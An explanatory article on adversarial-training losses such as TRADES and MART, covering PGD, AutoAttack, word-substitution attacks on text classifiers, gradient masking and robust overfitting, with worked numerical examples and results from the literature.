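# Adversarial-training losses designed for images (TRADES, MART, MMA, CLP) and their results on language models

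## Adversarial training on images and on text

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets them wrong. An example might be a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels, or a film review with a few words replaced by synonyms. These examples are generated throughout training, against the model's current weights. The method was first developed mainly for image classification, where researchers later proposed refinements to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Four of these are TRADES, MART, MMA and clean logit pairing (CLP). In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that variants such as TRADES and MMA brought no improvement for text classifiers. There are several competing explanations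 for why a refinement that helps on images would not help on text, and they all rely on the same few definitions.

### Scores, probabilities and losses

A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

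Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by the same number above 1 keeps the classes in the same order but pushes the top probability towards 1, which matters for testing.

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. For one positive review, it gives the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An attacker swaps a few words, and the probabilities become (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the model now labels the review negative. With the third logit fixed at zero, the logits are about (1.95, 0.69, 0) before the swap and (1.39, 1.61, 0) after it.

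Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class, $-\log p_y$. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls to zero. The review's clean cross-entropy is $-\log 0.7 = 0.357$, and its adversarial cross-entropy, computed on the attacked text, is $-\log 0.4 = 0.916$. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) also uses 0.7 for a positive review, and compares the resulting loss with the loss of 1.2 if the review were negative, a class to which the model gives only 0.3. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it.

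Only the true class's probability enters the cross-entropy. KL divergence compares two whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence from the clean prediction to the attacked one is $0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1}$, or about 0.208. In the opposite direction it is 0.234, so the order matters. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The formula does not use the true label, so a model that gives the same wrong distribution for both texts has a divergence of zero. A consistency term is a penalty on the difference between a model's outputs for two inputs. KL divergence is one way to measure that difference, and the distance between the two sets of logits is another.

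### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside that average, one who may alter each input before the model sees it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} L(\theta, x_i', y_i)$$

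Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $y_i$ is the true class of the input $x_i$, $\mathcal{S}(x_i)$ is the set of versions of $x_i$ that the attacker may substitute for it, and $L$ is the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. If the loss stays small enough for every version in $\mathcal{S}(x_i)$, no attack restricted to that set can fool the model on that input.

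Anyone using the formula must separately choose a perturbation set, a training attack and a training loss. The perturbation set contains all the changed versions of an input that the attacker may use. The training attack is the search that picks a harmful member of that set at each training step. It is nearly always approximate, since nobody can check every member. The training loss is the quantity that the weights are then adjusted to reduce. Plain adversarial training in the form above uses only the adversarial cross-entropy, which is 0.916 for the review. An older form, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015, uses a weighted average of the clean and adversarial cross-entropies, which is 0.636 with equal weights.

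The three decisions can fail independently. Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the same loss and perturbation set but two different searches. One was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. When perturbations were large, the networks trained with FGSM overfitted to the narrow family of examples it produces and had no resistance to a search with several steps. The search was at fault, but someone who saw only the final accuracy could easily have blamed the loss.

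Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, also gives some theoretical support for training on the inputs the search finds. It implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input gives a direction in which the weights can move to reduce the worst-case loss. These networks are not smooth everywhere, so the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, and the search finds only approximate maxima. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

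### Projected gradient descent

To a classifier an image is a list of pixel values, and the usual perturbation set is a norm ball: all the points within a fixed distance of the original. Mądry and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ distance, under which the ball holds every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most $\varepsilon$. Their training attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

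$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, pixel by pixel, whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss. Taking its sign throws away the size and keeps the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value. (Despite its name the method climbs. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

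On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and trained with seven PGD steps of size 2. The network's clean accuracy, the share of unchanged test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%. Its accuracy under attack, the same share after an attacker has changed the images, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. An equally large network with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, which is 7.9 percentage points higher.

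To test how well PGD searches for high-loss perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The maxima it found were far apart but had almost the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence is about pixel perturbations within a norm ball and doesn't automatically carry over to other perturbation sets.

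### AutoAttack

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger search might have succeeded where this one failed. The worst overestimates come from gradient masking, where some property of the model keeps the search from finding harmful inputs that exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced one cause to the scale of the logits. If a model's logits are very large, the probability of the true class is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant changes none of the model's decisions, but on one CIFAR-10 model it made the attack work again.

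Their remedy, AutoAttack, has become the standard test for image models. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One maximizes the cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that flips the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. The model with the oversized logits had an accuracy of 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD alone, and 40.22% under all four attacks.

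Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. It found lower accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Plain adversarial training held up well: a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) ranks image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, though its makers also invite attacks tailored to particular defences. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at the default $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, AutoAttack alters images so strongly that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This objection is relevant to whether an attack would get past a filter in practice, but much less to whether the classifier itself is robust.

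### From pixels to words

In their standard form, all four parts of AutoAttack search a norm ball of pixel values, which text does not have. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector called its embedding. The classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained used embeddings of 300 numbers per word. Embeddings are ordinary vectors, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them, just as it does for pixels. But the vocabulary occupies only scattered points in that space, so a PGD step will almost always land on a vector that belongs to no word, which an attacker who has to submit actual text cannot use.

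The other difficulty is preserving meaning. Any changed word is noticeable, unlike a shift of a few units in a pixel, and a badly chosen word changes what the sentence says. Work on word substitution therefore starts from synonym sets, lists of words assumed to be able to replace a given word without changing the meaning. Wang and colleagues defined a word's synonym set as every word whose embedding is within a distance of 0.5 of its own. They used embeddings corrected by "counter-fitting", which removes antonyms from a word's neighbours, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and can otherwise end up close together. They also allowed at most 25% of words to be changed.

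Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set different limits in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They let the attacker change 30% of the words in AG's News, a collection of short news items averaging 44 words, but only 10% in IMDB, a collection of much longer film reviews. They allowed at most 50 synonyms per word, required a minimum similarity between the original and changed texts as measured by a separate model, and limited how often the attacker could query the classifier. They acknowledged that 50 neighbouring words are not guaranteed to all be true synonyms. A perturbation set for text therefore only approximates "same meaning", and two papers that report accuracy under synonym substitution may have tested against quite different sets.

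These sets are finite but very large. In a text of 40 words with four synonyms for each, there are about $9 \times 10^{14}$ ways to change exactly ten words. Some defences train on a continuous region instead, which makes gradient steps possible again. The region can be, for example, a norm ball around each embedding or the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, which is the smallest convex region that contains all their embeddings. Both kinds of region include points that don't correspond to any real text.

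### The recurring attacks on text

Most word-substitution attacks work in two stages, as Li and colleagues describe them: find a position that matters to the prediction, then pick the replacement that does the most damage there. A white-box attacker can see the inside of the model, including its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only what comes out. These attacks recur throughout the literature:

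- PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, comes from Ren et al. (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It swaps words one after another, weighing how far each swap lowers the model's confidence against how much the prediction depends on that word. The version in the software library TextAttack takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary.
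- Greedy search, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeatedly makes whichever synonym swap most reduces confidence in the true class.
- Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts and breeds new candidates from the most damaging ones. An improved version can replace the word at the same position more than once.
- TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks words by how much the score changes when each is deleted. It then tries nearby synonyms that have the same part of speech and keep the sentence similar in meaning.
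- *TextBugger* (2018) introduced an attack that mixes typing errors with word swaps. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, list its five edits: inserting, deleting or swapping characters, and substituting a lookalike or a word of similar meaning.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, has the language model BERT propose replacements that fit the surrounding sentence, so it needs no fixed synonym list.

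Only the white-box version of TextBugger needs gradients, which it uses to find the important words. Its black-box version and all the other attacks can work from output scores, and they are still effective. When Li and colleagues attacked an undefended BERT classifier on AG's News, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 19.1% under TextFooler, 23.5% under TextBugger and 27.2% under BERT-Attack.

Attacks that don't use gradients are convenient for an attacker, but training against them takes a lot of computation because the trainer needs new adversarial examples every time the weights change. Jin and colleagues counted an average of 357 queries per text when TextFooler attacked BERT on AG's News. At that rate, one pass through the 120,000 training texts would take about 43 million queries, while the image recipe of Mądry and colleagues needs seven gradient computations per picture. Earlier attempts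 at adversarial training on text used far fewer adversarial examples than image training does, and Wang and colleagues attributed the limited gains of those attempts to this shortage.

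## TRADES and MART: keeping clean and attacked predictions close

Generating new adversarial examples for images takes little compute, so image researchers could concentrate on what a model should learn from each one. TRADES and MART both use a consistency term, the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an input. TRADES adds this term to the cross-entropy on clean inputs, while MART adds it to a strengthened cross-entropy on attacked inputs. The difference matters most when the consistency term has a small weight, because TRADES then does little to make the model robust.

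### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES with an argument about two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The model computes one score $f(x)$, and its sign is the predicted class, so a prediction is right when $f(x)y > 0$. The argument uses three error rates:

- The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong with no attacker present.
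- The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of inputs for which at least one member of the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ gets a wrong prediction.
- The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets right, but that an attacker can push across the line where the predicted class changes.

The perturbation set contains the original input, so every natural error is also a robust error. Any other robust error must be an input that the model gets right until someone changes it, which is a boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, and therefore

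$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of at least 54.2% under a 20-step PGD attack. Boundary error made up the 41.5-point difference.

Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase the error that attacks add, and vice versa. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example with points on a line divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ whose classes alternate. A classifier that has learned the strips has no natural error, but an attacker who can move each point by $\varepsilon$ can always reach the next strip, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no attacker can change its answers, so its robust error is 50%. They wanted a loss with an adjustable weight between the two kinds of error, so that the trainer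 could decide how much clean accuracy to give up.

### From error rates to a loss

An error rate is a count, and small changes to the weights usually leave a count unchanged, which gives gradient descent nothing to work with. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss $\phi$, a function of $f(x)y$ that is large for wrong predictions and falls gradually as the score becomes more clearly right. The bound of Zhang, Xing and colleagues requires that $\phi$ is never negative, that $\phi(0) \geq 1$, and that $\phi$ is "classification-calibrated". This last condition means, roughly, that a model can't reach the lowest possible average loss while siding with the less likely class. The hinge, exponential and base-2 logistic losses all qualify. For any such loss, any data distribution and any $\lambda > 0$,

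$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\leq\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach, $R_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and $R^*_\phi$ is the lowest value this loss could take. The function $\psi$ depends only on $\phi$ and relates excess surrogate loss to excess error. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$.

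The first term on the right bounds the natural error, by a known result. The second term comes from replacing the boundary error with something at least as large, the probability that some $x'$ in the set has a score of the opposite sign to $x$, whether or not the model was right about $x$. Opposite signs make the product $f(x')f(x)$ negative, and dividing by $\lambda$ doesn't change that. The standard surrogates are at least 1 for any negative number, so the average of the largest surrogate value is at least that probability.

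Only the first term uses the true label, while the second compares the model's outputs on two inputs. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the perturbation set, so the theory doesn't limit TRADES to images. The set could be a finite list of reviews with synonyms swapped in, as long as it included the original. But the bound requires the true maximum over the set. If a weak search misses that maximum, it returns a smaller value, which may not be a valid bound.

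Zhang, Xing and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight in the worst case, meaning that it can't be improved for some data distributions and classifiers. They tested it on models that separate handwritten 1s from 3s, and the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. The models kept over 99% accuracy under attack on this easy task, so the small gap is little evidence that the bound is tight on harder ones.

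The loss used in practice departs from the theorem in several ways. It drops $\psi^{-1}$ and leaves $\lambda$ to make up for it, and it replaces the product of two scores with a measure that works for many classes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues write this measure as a general loss between two outputs, and the standard choice is KL divergence. With $p(x)$ for the vector of class probabilities and $\beta = 1/\lambda$, the TRADES objective is

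$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \beta \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \Big]$$

An earlier method, virtual adversarial training, had already used a KL penalty of this kind.

### How TRADES trains

For CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xing and colleagues repeated these steps for 100 passes through the data, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

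1. Compute the model's probabilities $p(x)$ for each clean image in a batch of 128.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the copy.
3. Compute the KL divergence between $p(x)$ and the prediction on the copy, and find its gradient with respect to the copy's pixels. Move every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that increases the divergence, then bring back any pixel that is now more than 0.031 from its original value. Do this ten times.
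4. Add the clean cross-entropy to $\beta$ times the final KL divergence, and move the weights a step in the direction that lowers the sum.

Without the noise in the second step, the search would never leave the original image, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

In the third step, the TRADES attack maximises the KL term without using the label, whereas the PGD of Mądry and colleagues maximises the cross-entropy. The TRADES attack therefore searches for the input that changes the prediction most, in any direction.

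Maximizing the cross-entropy and maximizing the KL divergence can select different adversarial examples. For instance, the model rated the film review (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for positive, negative and neutral, and an attacker might have two altered versions to choose from. One gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which flips the label. The other gives (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which makes the model more confident in the correct label. An attack that maximizes the cross-entropy picks the first, whose loss is 0.916 against 0.030. An attack that maximizes the KL divergence picks the second, whose divergence from the clean prediction is 0.462 against 0.208. Cases like this should become rarer as training goes on, since a model that already gives the true class 0.98 has little room to become more confident. But when the model gets an input wrong, an attack that maximizes the KL divergence can still move the prediction a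 long way towards the correct label.

In the fourth step the gradient passes through both predictions, so training can shrink the divergence by moving either one towards the other. Only the clean cross-entropy term uses the true label.

### The weight on the KL term

Zhang, Xing and colleagues ran their main experiments with $\beta$ at 1 and at 6, and 6 became the usual setting on CIFAR-10. With the film review's clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and attacked prediction of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the TRADES loss at $\beta = 6$ is

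$$0.357 + 6 \times 0.208 = 1.61$$

The consistency term accounts for 78% of this loss. If $\beta$ falls to 0.5, the loss is $0.357 + 0.5 \times 0.208 = 0.46$, and the term's share drops to 23%.

The smaller weight can also change which of two models has the lower loss. A second model might give the review probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) both before and after the attacker swaps the words. It is less confident than the first model, but its answer is right both times. Its KL divergence is zero, so its TRADES loss is 0.693 for any $\beta$. At $\beta = 6$ this is far below the first model's 1.61, so training favours the model that resists the attack. At $\beta = 0.5$ the first model has the lower loss, 0.46, even though the attacker fools it. For these numbers, the order changes at a $\beta$ of about 1.6.

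Measurements on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, at ten values of $\beta$. At 0.1, its accuracy was 91.31% on clean images and 26.53% under twenty steps of PGD. Accuracy under attack was 41.50% at 0.4, 43.37% at 0.6 and 50.64% at 5, where clean accuracy had fallen to 81.72%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same range of weights moved accuracy under attack only from 91.09% to 95.65% and barely changed clean accuracy. A badly chosen weight therefore hurts accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. This is relevant to text, where Wang, Yang and colleagues tested an altered version of the formula in 2021.

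### The experiment behind MART

MART, short for "misclassification aware adversarial training", gives separate attention to clean images that the model already misclassifies during training. An adversarial example is supposed to cause the model's mistake, but the model gets these images wrong without an attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether those images affect robustness differently from the rest.

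They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They set aside the 13% that it got wrong, and an equally large sample of those it got right. Then they retrained the network several times, each time treating one of these two groups differently while training on the other images as before, and measured accuracy under twenty steps of PGD:

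- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training made robustness drop sharply. Doing the same with the correctly classified group made only a slight difference.
- Using the weak single-step FGSM attack on the misclassified images hardly changed the result. On the correctly classified group, it tended to reduce robustness.
- Adding a KL consistency term to the loss on the misclassified images improved robustness a good deal. It helped less on the correctly classified group.

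Wang, Zou and colleagues concluded that the loss matters more than the search. Their results support this for the misclassified images, but a weaker search did harm for the images the model got right, which were 87% of the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that search strength is unimportant in general. They also assumed that the search was already moderately good, and every run used the same small network.

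### The MART loss

The first part of the MART loss is what they call boosted cross-entropy. With $\hat{x}$ for the adversarial example, it is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(\hat{x}, y) = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\hat{x})\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial cross-entropy. The second grows as the most probable wrong class gains probability, so it penalises one likely wrong class more than several unlikely ones. Wang, Zou and colleagues added it because adversarial examples make the boundary between classes more complicated, which requires a stronger classifier. They describe it as a simple boost that worked well in their experiments, and say others might work too.

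The second part is the KL term, and here the experiment on misclassified images comes in. If the model classifies the clean image correctly, then an attack that changes the predicted class also makes it wrong, so a penalty for changing class would only duplicate the penalty for being wrong. On a misclassified image the two penalties are different. In principle, then, only misclassified images need the consistency term. A hard rule of this sort has no useful gradient, so MART multiplies the KL term by one minus the probability that the model gives the true class on the clean image:

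$$\ell_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}(\hat{x}, y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The $\lambda$ in this formula is a weight like the $\beta$ of TRADES, rather than the inverse of that weight. Wang, Zou and colleagues set it to 5 for their main CIFAR-10 comparison. The effective weight on the KL term is then 0.05 for an image whose true class has a probability of 0.99, and 4.5 for one whose true class has a probability of 0.1. They generate the training attacks with ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. They also tried maximising the KL divergence instead, as TRADES does, and saw no benefit.

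For the film review, the boosted cross-entropy is $-\log 0.4 - \log(1 - 0.5) = 0.916 + 0.693 = 1.609$. The KL term adds $5 \times 0.208 \times 0.3 = 0.313$, and the total is 1.92. The consistency term supplies only 16% of it. Here are the losses side by side for the model that the attack fools and the less confident one that it does not affect:

| Loss | Fooled model: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), then (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | Steady model: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) both times |
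|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| TRADES, weight 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| MART, weight 5 | 1.92 | 1.05 |
| MART, weight 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.05 |

With the weight set to zero, TRADES is ordinary training on clean data, while MART is still adversarial training with a slightly modified cross-entropy. A badly chosen weight should therefore harm MART much less, and Wang, Zou and colleagues found that MART's robustness was steadier than that of TRADES when they varied both weights from 0.5 to 50.

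In ablations of the MART loss, removing either the KL term or the factor $1 - p_y(x)$ lowered robustness substantially, as did replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. Computing the boosted cross-entropy on clean images, which makes MART resemble TRADES, led to severe overfitting late in training.

### The first results on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Xing and colleagues compared TRADES with the network of Mądry and colleagues, using their own version of twenty-step PGD. The Mądry network kept 47.04% accuracy under this attack, while TRADES networks of the same type kept 56.61% at $\beta = 6$ and 49.14% at $\beta = 1$. Clean accuracy was 87.30% for the Mądry network, 84.92% for TRADES at $\beta = 6$ and 88.64% at $\beta = 1$. Raising PGD to 1,000 steps only reduced the $\beta = 6$ network's accuracy from 56.61% to 56.43%. Other attacks in the comparison were much too weak to be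 informative. The $\beta = 6$ network kept 81.24% accuracy against one of them, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W).

TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. Attackers could see only the predicted labels, and on average they had to change images 11.41% more to fool the TRADES entry than to fool the runner-up.

A year later, Wang, Zou and colleagues reported a further improvement. They trained WideResNet-34-10, a large network often used in this research, and gave two accuracy figures for each method under twenty-step PGD. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and "last" is the accuracy at the end.

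| Training method | Clean | Under attack, best | Under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% |

MART's lead over TRADES was 4.2 points at the end of training but 2.2 points at the best checkpoints. About half of the final lead came from TRADES losing more robustness late in training than MART did.

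### MART under AutoAttack

Both papers relied mainly on PGD, and MART's lead did not survive the stronger test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes both methods as baselines, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ten-step PGD:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
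| TRADES | 84.02% | 51.59% | 50.48% | 48.93% | 46.98% |
| MART | 81.92% | 52.12% | 51.08% | 48.25% | 45.88% |

MART's accuracy is half a point higher than TRADES's under PGD but about a point lower under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is also lower. Switching from twenty-step PGD to AutoAttack lowers TRADES's accuracy by 4.6 points and MART's by 6.2. On CIFAR-100, the two are level under PGD, and TRADES leads by 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

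Wang, Zou and colleagues had checked for gradient masking in 2020. An attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD, and attacks with access to the model beat attacks without it. These checks can rule out a badly broken defence, but they are less suited to catching an overestimate of one or two points, which is enough to change the order of these two methods.

### Early stopping

The gap between "best" and "last" comes from robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack on new images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while it keeps rising on the training images. Early stopping keeps the weights from the peak. A trainer saves the model regularly, attacks each saved copy on images held out from training, and keeps the copy that is most accurate under attack.

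In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with early stopping could match the gains from almost all the improvements proposed since Mądry and colleagues, including TRADES. The WideResNet results from Wang, Zou and colleagues are consistent with this. Plain adversarial training had 52.68% accuracy under attack at its best checkpoint, while TRADES had 53.16% at the end of training. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final one can therefore produce most of an apparent improvement. With both methods at their best checkpoints, TRADES was still 3.7 points ahead in that experiment.

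*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* described the result of Rice and colleagues as puzzling, because the TRADES code already stopped training early, one epoch (a full pass through the training data) after the learning rate dropped. Even without early stopping, Rice and colleagues also got much more robustness from plain adversarial training than Mądry and colleagues had reported. Differences in training details seemed to explain this. TRADES used a weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The two also started the attack from different kinds of noise and ran the network's normalisation layers in different modes while searching for adversarial examples. None of these settings is part of the loss, but readers who compare losses by their published numbers attribute the settings' effects to the loss.

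Later work on the cause of robust overfitting complicates the case for MART. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, even at the epoch when each model was most robust. The larger WideResNet-34-10 reduced the number to 1,559, so these images are too hard for a given network rather than mislabelled or corrupt. Plain adversarial training overfitted more as Lee and Chung increased the share of such images in the training set, up to 20%. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that a small number of unlearnable examples is enough to make adversarial training memorise noise and lose robustness on new data.

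These are largely the images that MART weights most. Lee and Chung did not test MART, and its extra weight is on consistency, which does not force the model towards a label it can't learn, although the boosted cross-entropy does push towards that label. Lee and Chung's results suggest that the benefit of concentrating on misclassified images depends on whether the network is large enough to learn them.

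### When TRADES looks more robust than it is

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES runs differing only in random seed can produce very different results. They trained on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. One run had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap. Another had 28.72% under PGD and 10.42% under AutoAttack. Anyone choosing between the two by PGD accuracy would have picked the second, which also had higher clean accuracy.

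Most of the damage in the second run came from Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, which left the model with 12.15% accuracy. That a search without gradients did so much better than PGD is a clear sign of gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues then counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. These are the numbers of unstable runs out of ten at a learning rate of 0.1:

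| Weight $\beta$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lower learning rates helped at $\beta = 3$, where all ten runs with a batch size of 128 were stable at a learning rate of 0.01. At $\beta = 1$, every run failed at every setting tested. Datasets with more classes were also more prone to the problem, so the counts for CIFAR-100 don't give the rates for CIFAR-10.

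Their explanation starts from the fact that the training attack and the training loss use the same KL divergence, which doesn't depend on the label. The attack increases the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, and the weight update reduces it. A model can lower the loss by becoming robust, but it can also do so by making the loss surface around each image so jagged that ten gradient steps fail to find a large divergence even though one exists.

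Measurements from an unstable run fit this explanation. In the epoch when the instability began, the gradient of the KL term spiked repeatedly while that of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady, and a measure of how far the attack was from converging rose sharply. In some epochs the model even classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones. An attack that ignores the label can help the model this way, as with the version of the film review that made the model more confident in the right answer.

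Some runs recovered without intervention, with a small drop in clean training accuracy as the loss surface became smooth again. Li, Liang and colleagues based a remedy on this recovery. They monitor the convergence measure during training and add Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever the measure passes a threshold. They also recommend changing the settings or retraining when the problem appears. The simplest precaution when reading older results is to distrust a TRADES model with a low $\beta$ unless someone has tested it with a gradient-free attack.

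### Where the two losses stand on images

TRADES still has a small advantage over plain adversarial training when both get the same treatment. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained WideResNet-34-10 models on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, number of epochs and type of optimiser for every method, three seeds each, and $\beta = 6$ for TRADES. They repeated the comparison with several kinds of data augmentation, meaning random alterations such as crops that add variety to the training images. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation across seeds:

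| Augmentation | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 51.63 ± 0.49% | 52.92 ± 0.35% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of the image) | 52.07 ± 0.38% | 53.28 ± 0.37% |
| AugMix (blends several altered copies) | 52.17 ± 0.18% | 47.71 ± 7.76% |

TRADES leads by 1.2 or 1.3 points in the first two rows, compared with the 9.6 points that Zhang, Xing and colleagues reported in 2019. In the third row it is behind, and its results vary widely between runs. Two runs at about 52% and one at about 39% would give this mean and deviation. Sournac and colleagues did not examine the individual runs for gradient masking, so the cause is uncertain. But they used the batch size, learning rate and $\beta$ at which Li, Liang and colleagues saw one run in ten fail on CIFAR-100.

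Additions to the training procedure now make a larger difference than the choice between these losses. For example, adversarial weight perturbation makes small harmful changes to the model's weights as well as to the images during training. With basic augmentation, it raised plain adversarial training to 53.57% and TRADES to 55.85% in the same benchmark. IKL-AT, which combines weight perturbation with a modified KL divergence, reached 56.18%. The strongest image methods in this benchmark therefore still compare predictions on clean and attacked inputs, but the original TRADES recipe is no longer among them.

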